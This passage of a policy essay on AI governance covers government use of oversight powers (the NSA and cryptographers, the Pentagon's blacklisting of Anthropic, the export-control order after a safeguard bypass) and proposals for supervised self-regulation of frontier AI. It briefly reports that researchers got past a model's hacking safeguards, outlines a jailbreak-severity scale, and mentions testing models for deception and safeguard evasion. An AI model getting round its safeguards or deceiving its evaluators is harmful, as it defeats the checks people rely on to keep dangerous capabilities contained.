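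So far, though, the documents do not show that the law caused companies to promise less. Anthropic did not cite the law as a reason for its revision. Companies seldom disclose a legal motive, but Anthropic had already moved its statutory duties into a separate document, which reduced the legal risk of its pause promise. Companies were also loosening their promises before the law could enforce them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, and Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since 2024.

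Any of several other events in the same months could have led a company to rewrite its rules. On the day Anthropic published its revision, the defence secretary gave the company a deadline to relax its usage policies. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, less than two weeks before the EU's powers took effect, and first paused training in August. It published new rules for disclosing incidents on 16 September, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, and California opened its formal investigation the same month. In the following weeks, six companies signed the White House Accord and California's governor ordered faster oversight of AI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

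Researchers could separate some of the causes by studying subjects that the laws cover but the summer's incidents did not involve, such as whistleblower protection. They could also compare companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, though few companies with so little revenue train such large models. From 2028, Illinois's audits will provide more evidence by comparing each company's conduct with its framework, but by then the companies will have had two years to write frameworks that are easy to follow.

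## When governments use oversight for other aims

If a state can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, officials may want to use that power for other aims. This is hard to prove because officials who do it will normally cite the power's proper purpose. It is even harder to prove in national security, where officials often have good reasons to explain little. American cryptographers faced this difficulty almost fifty years before AI developers did.

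### Cryptographers and the NSA, 1977 to 1981

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on ciphers in secret. Then university researchers began to publish ciphers strong enough to protect banks and private messages, which worried the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's two jobs conflict here, because reading foreign communications is easier when ciphers are weak, but protecting American communications requires strong ones.

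In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, that publishing cryptography papers might break arms export rules. MIT held back copies of a paper on RSA, a cipher that later protected much of the internet, until it had taken legal advice. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their ideas would be unconstitutional.

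By then the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, had imposed secrecy orders on two inventions. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device, and Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had built a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and CB radio. A 1951 law allowed the government to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national security, and an inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison. Davida and the Seattle group both went to the press. The government withdrew the order against Davida in June 1978 and the one against Nicolai in October. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, blamed Davida's case on a bureaucratic error.

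The NSA also tried to control funding for university cryptography research. Its officials told the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that paid for this research, that only the NSA had the authority to fund it. The foundation's lawyers could find no law giving the NSA that sole authority. Inman then argued publicly for some legal control over what cryptographers published.

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group to find a compromise. Its members included Davida, other academics and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended voluntary review instead of a statute. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. If an author and the agency disagreed, a committee of five would give its opinion, with three members drawn from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.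 Authors could still publish whatever they liked. Davida dissented because he thought even voluntary review would discourage research that the public needed to protect its data.

Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which seldom asked for changes, and the practice faded during the 1980s. The agency had wanted legal control but got a self-organised rule with no penalties. Cryptographers accepted the rule partly because they feared legislation.

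### Four tests

Diversion differs from both capture and honest error. Suppose a fire inspector closes a newspaper's printing works. If a rival printer arranged the closure to win its customers, that is capture. If the inspector misread the wiring, it is an error. If the mayor arranged it to silence the newspaper, it is diversion. The closure notice is the same in all three cases, so the newspaper has to look at how officials use the power to close premises if it wants to tell them apart.

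| Test | What suggests diversion | Why honest officials might fail it too |
|---|---|---|
| Does the power's legal purpose match its use? | Officials use a power that lawmakers wrote for a different danger | The danger is new and the law offers nothing better |
| Do officials treat like cases alike? | Others do the same thing and face no order | Officials heard about one case first |
| Do officials give reasons? | They give none, or their own records contradict them | The reasons are secret |
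| Does the demand stop when the stated risk is met? | It continues, or grows to cover something unrelated | Officials doubt that the danger has passed |

Of these tests, secrecy should count for less than an order that continues after the danger has passed. Suppose one in five closures like this is a diversion, and that honest officials withhold their reasons in 40 per cent of security cases and dishonest ones in 80 per cent. Silence then doubles the odds of diversion, which raises its probability from 20 to 33 per cent. Suppose also that honest officials keep an order going after the danger has passed in 10 per cent of cases and dishonest ones in 60 per cent. Persistence then multiplies the odds by six, which alone raises the probability from 20 to 60 per cent. Silence and persistence together raise it to 75 per cent, if the two are independent.

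The government gave inventors no reasons for the secrecy orders of 1978. The orders were also inconsistent, because a scientist could publish in a journal what an inventor could not patent. But the law did cover inventions like these, and the government withdrew the orders within months, so they look more like a mistake than an attempt to use oversight for other aims. The claim to control research funding is harder to excuse, because no law supported it. Even so, the NSA was apparently pursuing national security as it understood it, and gave its code-breaking more weight than other people's need for good ciphers. Officials can therefore harm a field's own practices without a hidden aim.

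### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, the company insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop them in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that the designation also stopped the Pentagon's partners from using Anthropic's products.

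The government had a serious argument. Armed forces do not want a supplier to decide which lawful missions its product will support, and they cannot easily check what a model will do. Justice Department lawyers told the court that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. They also said Anthropic might keep hidden access to its models after delivery, and cited the company's increasingly hostile statements in the press as a reason not to trust it.

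These concerns justify choosing another supplier. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, made this point on 26 March when she temporarily blocked the designation and the president's directive. She said the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command (Fortune, *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’*, 2026). Instead, Hegseth had used a rare power that the military normally uses against foreign adversaries.

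On 27 August Lin made the block permanent. MeriTalk reports that she found unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and a failure to give the company notice and a chance to respond. Her evidence bears on most of the tests:

- The record showed that Anthropic had no hidden access to models in national security systems, and Lin found its technology no riskier than any other opaque AI model.
- Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. A department that believed Anthropic would sabotage its software would hardly want to force the company to provide more of it.
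- Officials went on discussing sensitive work with Anthropic's Mythos model after the designation.
- Their own words at the time showed a wish to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government.

Courts seldom have such clear evidence of motive, because officials rarely announce it. This is the best-supported case in the AI record of a government using oversight for other aims, although the government was expected to appeal.

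Lin set aside final orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using Anthropic's products. But she ruled for the government on several more, among them the Commerce Department and NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. A three-judge appeals panel in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions while it considers a separate case. A court can refuse to suspend a measure without deciding that it is lawful, so the two courts have not yet contradicted each other on the main question.

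That second case concerns another designation, under a different statute. This is probably why Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, could say after Lin's judgment that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). By June, the department had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other suppliers, and it set 29 September as the deadline for removing the rest. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive was at the White House to sign the Accord on AI safety.

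Anthropic kept its two limits. The government did not obtain the unrestricted use it had demanded, but it penalised the company for keeping them. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. This shows how quickly a company that publicly refuses a customer can lose the business to a rival, though it does not show what OpenAI conceded.

The dispute may affect other developers more than it affected Anthropic. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports that the government then proposed contract terms that would let it use all the AI tools it buys as it chooses. A developer that wants such contracts now has a reason not to publish firm limits on military use, since a vague policy gives officials less to object to. Lin's judgment weakens this incentive by making retaliation riskier for the government. But the department can still buy elsewhere, and a company cannot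 use a First Amendment claim to win back a contract that its customer may lawfully end.

### The review of June 2026

The executive order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary review of unreleased models, had more to do with industry pressure than with any hidden aim of officials. The White House had planned to issue it on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the White House withdrew the draft at the last minute, amid opposition from executives and concerns from the president and his advisers. CSIS says the cut in government access from 90 days to 30 was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and others sympathetic to the industry. Executives who wanted a weaker order got one, which suggests regulatory capture, but theirs was not the only pressure on the president.

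Officials could still use the order for other aims. They decide through a classified process which models have enough hacking ability to fall under the review, so a developer cannot easily check whether they apply the threshold evenly. The White House chief of staff, a political appointee, helps choose the models. CSIS expected the order to change little in practice, because the main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, the federal testing centre.

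Ten days later, the letter to Anthropic made refusing the review look much riskier. In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations, according to press reports that HSF Kramer cites. By December, VandeHei (2026) was reporting in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several.

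If that is right, officials are running something close to a licensing system, which the order expressly did not create. This fails the test of legal purpose, but it need not be diversion. Officials may be exceeding their powers to pursue their stated aim of keeping dangerous hacking tools from spreading. The secrecy still hinders self-governance, because a company whose model the NSA has held back cannot tell its rivals what standard it failed to meet. Developers therefore cannot learn from the decision or build it into a common rule.

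### The export-control order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive told the government about this. After a day of tense calls, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals within 90 minutes.

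The security argument for the order is a serious one. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, which Anthropic itself describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials could not know in a few hours whether one gap in the safeguards would lead to others, and a suspension, unlike an attack, can be reversed. They told *Politico* that the order was a last resort after the company had refused to work with them.

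Suppose officials saw a 5 per cent chance that the gap would allow attacks costing $20 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. If suspending the models cost $50 million a day, the 18 days until the order was withdrawn would cost $900 million, so the suspension would be just worthwhile. But if early testing cut the chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $200 million, which would justify only four days. With these figures, an emergency order that was sensible on the first evening could be excessive a week later, so it matters how quickly officials test the risk.

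Anthropic disputed the danger from the start. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explains that weaker models, including some from OpenAI and a Chinese developer, could produce the results that had alarmed officials. None of those models faced an order. Officials could answer that the weaker models had no stronger version behind their safeguards. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter asking for the order to be reversed. They feared the order would discourage companies from building tools that help defenders find flaws.

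Export-control law was poorly suited to the order's purpose, because it governs transfers to foreigners and the danger from hackers does not depend on nationality. Read literally, the order let an American criminal use Fable but barred a foreign engineer at Anthropic who was repairing its safeguards. No government had used the law to restrict access to a frontier model before. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls this use unprecedented and says it raises doubts about the order's legality. Officials may have chosen export-control law because it was the only power that could take effect within an evening.

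On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-law term for the risk that a product reaches people who should not have it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes had persuaded officials.

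By the fourth test, the order looks more like a hasty security measure than a punishment. The Commerce Department restored Anthropic's models in 18 days, once it had a repair, while the Pentagon was still excluding the company four months after their dispute began. That dispute makes suspicion reasonable, and the lack of published reasons sustains it, but together they don't establish diversion.

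### What the June settlement produced

Anthropic's statement is the best evidence of what it agreed to, though it presents the company's conduct favourably. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests from ordinary programmers more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they already thought this of the old safeguards, the new classifier may have mattered less to the outcome than the negotiations did.

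Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises go beyond repairing one gap, but they all concern security, and some extended nearly two years of existing cooperation, so they don't suggest that the government was using oversight for other aims.

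The joint industry work was a draft. Anthropic had started to write a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, meaning a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Its partners were Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, the group with access to Mythos. The proposal scored each technique on four points:

1. How much more an attacker could do than with existing tools.
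2. How many different tasks the technique works for.
3. How little effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
4. How easily others could find or obtain it.

Such a scale could have helped in June, when the company and the government agreed that a weakness existed but disagreed about how serious it was. By Anthropic's account, the weakness would have scored low on the first point because other models could do the same. A company that has just lost its product over a weakness has an interest in a scale that rates the weakness as minor, so the scale will be more credible if the company's rivals and the government help to set it. In June, Anthropic described the scale as unfinished, and it did not bind any other company.

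The order overrode Anthropic's judgement about when a model was safe to release, but it also led to stronger safeguards at the company and prompted a shared rule. It could, however, weaken the way developers check each other. Self-governance depends on developers examining each other's models and finding faults, as Amazon's researchers did. If such a finding can shut down a product within hours, companies may become slower to let outsiders test their models, or partners may hesitate to report what they find. A common scale would reduce that risk only if the government also agreed to use it.

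HSF Kramer suggested that other companies may do better negotiating with the government than suing it. Anthropic's experience supports this. After negotiating with the Commerce Department, it had its models back in under three weeks. Its lawsuit against the Pentagon took more than five months to reach a final judgment, and although Anthropic won, it still lost the work. Companies that act on this lesson will settle more disputes in private, which gives other developers no rule to follow. In June, Anthropic itself asked instead for rules in law that apply equally to every frontier developer.

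### Political content rules in China and the United States

Officials can also direct the content that models produce. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines state power or national unity. They also protect personal data and intellectual property. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

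Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, a developer needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample. The developer needs another 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. A developer therefore cannot comply by blocking every political question and has to teach the model which political answers are acceptable.

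These measures pass the first test for diversion because their political purpose is written in the text. The test detects only hidden aims, and a government can openly write a bad aim into law. An open aim harms companies' own rules at least as much as a hidden one. A Chinese developer cannot adopt a policy of political neutrality for its public service, whatever its engineers or users would prefer. The approval process that checks privacy and safety also enforces censorship, so a company cannot support one part and refuse the other.

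The American order of July 2025 on "woke AI" is much narrower. It covers only models that federal agencies buy, and requires those models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. According to Morrison Foerster's *A Call to Action*, agencies can write the requirement into contracts, charge a developer the cost of removing a model that fails it, and ask to see the developer's instructions to the model and its test results.

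A government may reasonably want its staff to use unbiased tools, but this order may not be applied consistently. Its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration opposes, and the administration's own officials will judge whether a model is neutral. A model slanted the other way would also violate the order's general wording, but those officials are less likely to notice it. The early radio commission's standard for renewing licences was just as open to interpretation, and the commission used it against a broadcaster who had attacked city officials. The AI order gives officials less power than the commission had, since a developer that loses a federal contract can still sell to everyone else.

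Even so, it reaches beyond procurement. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for the government, so a change it makes to win a federal contract may affect all its users. In its accompanying plan, the administration told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks, which companies use voluntarily. The law firm Morrison Foerster advised government contractors to reconsider their efforts to follow voluntary frameworks written before the plan. This is unusually direct evidence that official hostility can weaken voluntary rules, since a law firm is warning companies that following them has become a risk.

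The disclosure terms could make developers more open or more guarded. A developer that must show officials how it shapes a model's answers may decide to publish that information, which would make its rules easier to check. Or it may write as little as possible about its values, so that officials find nothing to dispute.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, news organisations reported that the NSA was again trying to limit civilian research on cryptography. Private discussions had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some weeks before the news came out, the administration asked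 them to pause this work. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the NSA wanted any further research confined to small teams that coordinate closely with it. The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about the request, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

Outsiders do not know whether every company complied. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a report that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in mid-November to stop using its models on problems whose solutions could break ciphers. The reports do not date the NSA's request precisely, so this instruction could have been the company's own decision or a response to the NSA.

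In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. But they announced no pause and defended continued testing. They endorsed Goldwasser's (2026) argument, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

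The security case for oversight is stronger than it was in 1978, when a university cipher mainly threatened the NSA's ability to read other people's messages. Today, a new method of attack could expose banks, hospitals and governments, and thieves could steal it from a company's computers. VandeHei reports that officials feared such theft by China.

A request is hard to judge by the first test because it invokes no law. Companies are free in principle to refuse, but they know that the same government can hold back a model or withdraw one, as it did in June. They also cannot appeal against a request. The government does well on the second test because it approached several rivals. It gave no public reasons, but publishing detailed ones could have helped attackers work out where to look.

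The agency's two jobs create the main suspicion. An agency that breaks codes might want to keep a new weakness for itself, and a pause would help it do so. Its public conduct suggests otherwise. On 2 December the NSA (2026) told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer ciphers without these weaknesses. An agency that wanted to exploit the old ciphers would have little reason to hurry people away from them. This evidence is not conclusive, because many organisations will take years to switch, and anyone who has stored messages encrypted with the old ciphers could still read them later. The fourth test will provide more evidence, since security will be a weaker explanation if the NSA still wants control over the research after the main systems have moved.

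The field already had its own way of handling such discoveries. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on two ciphers that did not endanger any system in use. In November the company found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards and showed it privately to several cryptographers before publication. An independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, then assessed the work and found no practical break (Knodel, *How to Respond*, 2026). According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the panel published its verdict on 30 November, the day Anthropic released the papers.

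The companies turned to the government about the more dangerous findings and published no such assessment of them. They might have withheld the details anyway, since cryptographers also delay disclosure when a weakness affects working systems. A senior British official has confirmed that the discovery is real, but outside experts cannot check the companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat.

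The companies did strengthen some of their own rules, tightening security around their most capable models and adding safeguards to stop those models from helping anyone attack widely used ciphers. The request may have hastened this, or the companies' alarm at the findings may have been enough to prompt it.

The 1981 arrangement gave researchers more protection than this one does, judging by what is public so far. An author who disagreed with the NSA could ask a committee for its opinion and then publish regardless of what the committee said. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic who thinks the public should know more would have to persuade an employer that is already consulting the government about what to disclose.

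## Self-regulation under public supervision

Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces the rules, and a public agency must approve them and can overrule the industry body. Practitioners contribute what they know, companies cannot opt out, and a company that objects to a decision can appeal. This arrangement falls between the committee that the universities' group proposed for cryptography papers in 1981, which could only advise, and the Commerce Department, which could compel Anthropic in June 2026 without publishing its reasons.

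*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that Congress has used self-regulation under public supervision for stockbrokers, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Since the spring of 2026, AI companies and some officials have proposed the same arrangement for frontier models.

### What the agency has to be able to do

In Case A of the five-lab example, compulsory membership is nearly enough to produce a good rule. Every lab gains if all of them adopt the safety measure, so they will write the rule themselves once the sixth developer can no longer stay out and take their customers. In Case B, each lab loses 5 even if everyone complies. The labs therefore never propose the measure, and an agency that can only veto bad rules cannot make them adopt it.

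An agency that can write a rule itself can give labs a reason to write their own. Suppose officials know less about the work than the labs do, so the agency's rule costs each lab 14 instead of 10 for the same benefit of 5. Each lab then loses 9 under the agency's rule and 5 under its own, so it would rather draft its own. But if the labs think the agency will act only with probability *p*, they lose 9*p* on average by waiting, which is more than 5 only when *p* is above about 0.56. An agency that seldom uses its power will therefore get few rules written by labs, even if its legal power is broad.

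American law gives some regulators more power than others over the rules of the industry bodies they supervise. According to Thomas, the federal energy regulator can order the electricity grid's reliability body to propose a standard on a given subject, but cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can add to or delete the rules of any body it supervises. Thomas proposes letting an AI supervisor request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry's draft is inadequate.

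Courts may require something similar, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand lawmaking to private bodies. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the new horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could only approve or reject its rules. Congress soon let the commission change them.

Officials could also divert such a power to other aims. Thomas argues that this risk has grown now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and that the industry body's board would be the main protection against political pressure. He would require the supervisor to give reasons, take public comment and stay within a fixed list of subjects. These limits would make this harder, but they would also slow the agency in Case B, where the public needs it to act.

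### How securities dealers came to police themselves

In the 1930s, thousands of American dealers traded shares and bonds by telephone, outside the stock exchanges. They wrote a code of conduct under a New Deal law, but the code lost its legal force when the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935. A voluntary successor could not bind dealers who did not join.

The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers form associations under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year and became the only general association to do so. Membership was voluntary at first, but the Act let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. If a member sold a bond to other members for $98 and to the public for $100, a dealer outside the association also had to pay $100 and so could not resell the bond at a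 profit. Unlike the five labs in the earlier example, the association controlled something that newcomers needed.

Congress later strengthened both the SEC's oversight and the association's authority. In 1975 it required the SEC to approve most of the association's rule changes in advance and let the SEC amend the rules itself. In 1983 it made membership compulsory for nearly all dealers. The association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

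Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how FINRA works. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Minor rule changes take effect when FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes go through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA examines its members and can fine them, suspend them or ban them from the business.

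A member that disagrees with a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. If the penalty would destroy the company, it matters whether the review comes before the penalty takes effect. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI developer would have a similar complaint if it had to withdraw its main model before the decision was reviewed.

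### The missing odd eighths

The best-documented failure of this system began with a pattern in share prices. A dealer quotes a price to buy a share and a slightly higher price to sell it, and keeps the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest ordinary spread was 12.5 cents.

In a 1994 paper, finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 data on 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, the market that NASD owned. They reported that dealers almost never quoted 70 of these shares, including Apple's, in odd eighths such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Prices of similar shares on the main exchanges used every eighth. Without odd eighths, the spread between a share's buying and selling prices could not fall below 25 cents, so a customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged quotes lost at least $250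 instead of $125.

The two professors suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding. Economists who defended the dealers replied that traders in many markets prefer round prices. But when newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in several of the largest shares began quoting odd eighths almost at once, and those shares' spreads fell by nearly half. A long-standing preference for round prices is unlikely to have changed that quickly.

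In July 1996 the Justice Department settled an antitrust case with 24 firms, which admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to let monitors listen to some of their traders' calls. The next month the SEC published a report describing how traders telephoned dealers who had narrowed a spread to press them to stop. NASD had seen signs of the practice but had not investigated properly. It had been much more eager to discipline small firms that used an automatic trading system to profit at the big dealers' expense.

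The dealers governed themselves well by Ostrom's standards. They could see one another's quotes on a screen, traded together every day, and punished anyone who broke the convention. But the convention benefited them at their customers' expense. The case also comes closer than early radio to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the public interest in competitive prices is clear and investigators had recordings of the traders.

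By then, the SEC had supervised NASD for more than half a century and had approved its rules. One rule limited how far a dealer's spread could exceed those of its competitors, which gave every dealer a reason to resent a colleague who narrowed a spread. Two outsiders, rather than NASD or the SEC, exposed the problem, and they were able to because they could get the trading data.

Outside intervention then changed how the association worked. NASD separated its regulatory arm from the market it ran, gave at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry, and promised to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. A new SEC rule also required dealers, from January 1997, to display customers' orders that offered a better price than their own quotes, which let the public compete with them. A later study by Christie, Schultz and others found that spreads fell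 by roughly another 30 per cent. This supports giving a supervisor the power to write rules, because the dealers had no reason to propose one that would reduce their income.

The reforms did not end complaints about leniency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than proper compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". It applied the label to no firms in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, counted at least 13 that deserved it.

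### Hassabis's plan

Google proposed a version of this system for AI in June 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published his own plan. He called the June orders against Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He became DeepMind's chair in August and intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

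Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes an American standards body under federal oversight, with most of its money coming from the industry. He told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on its board. The plan has these steps:

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that reaches certain scores on them counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer publishes the weights.
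2. Developers voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States.

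The body would write its first tests in consultation with developers and later keep some secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Starting with voluntary tests is practical because nobody yet knows how to test these models reliably, and a compulsory test that gave wrong results could block safe models and pass dangerous ones. But Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide when the tests are ready. Companies that would rather not face a compulsory test would fund and advise the body, and could keep delaying the test by finding another flaw to fix first. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the pragmatic argument for starting voluntarily but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory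 system.

The voluntary stage also gives a reckless developer little reason to join. Hassabis expects the "frontier" label to carry prestige, but prestige is worth much less than the dealers' discount. A company that skips the review can release its model up to 30 days sooner.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a form of supervised self-regulation. Companies would first publish safety frameworks, and outside auditors would check each year whether they had followed them. A company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to a new body. Audits of the models would come later.

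Google wants confidentiality to protect trade secrets and keep security flaws from attackers, which are good reasons to withhold some details. But if all the reports stayed secret, outsiders could not do what Christie and Schultz did with share prices. Publishing a summary of each audit, with the same measures for every company, would reveal few secrets and might let outsiders notice a pattern that the body had missed.

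### A licensing agency and an international forum

In an essay on 10 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A government agency would make the final decision. People often compare his idea to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers.

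Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Each company would hire a qualified evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and would publish a review.

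If either the company's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already on sale. Anthropic presents this as one possible approach and accepts that lawmakers might begin with something lighter.

It also suggests ways to prevent a repeat of what happened to it in June. The agency might have to ask a court for each penalty, with a fast procedure for emergencies. It could act only on listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. These limits address most of the four tests for diversion, but the agency could then do little about a danger that both the company and its chosen evaluator had overlooked.

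Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. This is at least an attempt to reach foreign developers directly. Kahn points out that an American body controlling access to the American market could not stop another country from building a dangerous model for its own army. Altman's forum would have the same difficulty with a country that already had good models and did not need American ones.

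OpenAI's proposal for US law is less strict than Anthropic's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the official evaluator in OpenAI's June framework could not block a release.

Thomas prefers an industry body to a licensing agency mainly because an agency would struggle to hire qualified staff. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Congress could in theory let an agency pay that much, raise its own fees and skip the usual rule-making delays, but he says Congress has never given a direct regulator all these freedoms, while it has repeatedly given them to supervised industry bodies. The supervisor would still need enough experts to know when to overrule the body. Kahn reports that CAISI, the federal testing centre that Thomas would build up for this role, lost its director in July after about three months,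 and that the administration had dropped its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

### From a federal plan to a private one

For a few weeks in the summer, a publicly supervised body looked likely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped write a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and by mid-July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Banks worried about hacking would have helped set the standards alongside AI companies. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised Hassabis's version. Even David Sacks, who had opposed anything like a licensing system, thought it better than direct federal regulation.

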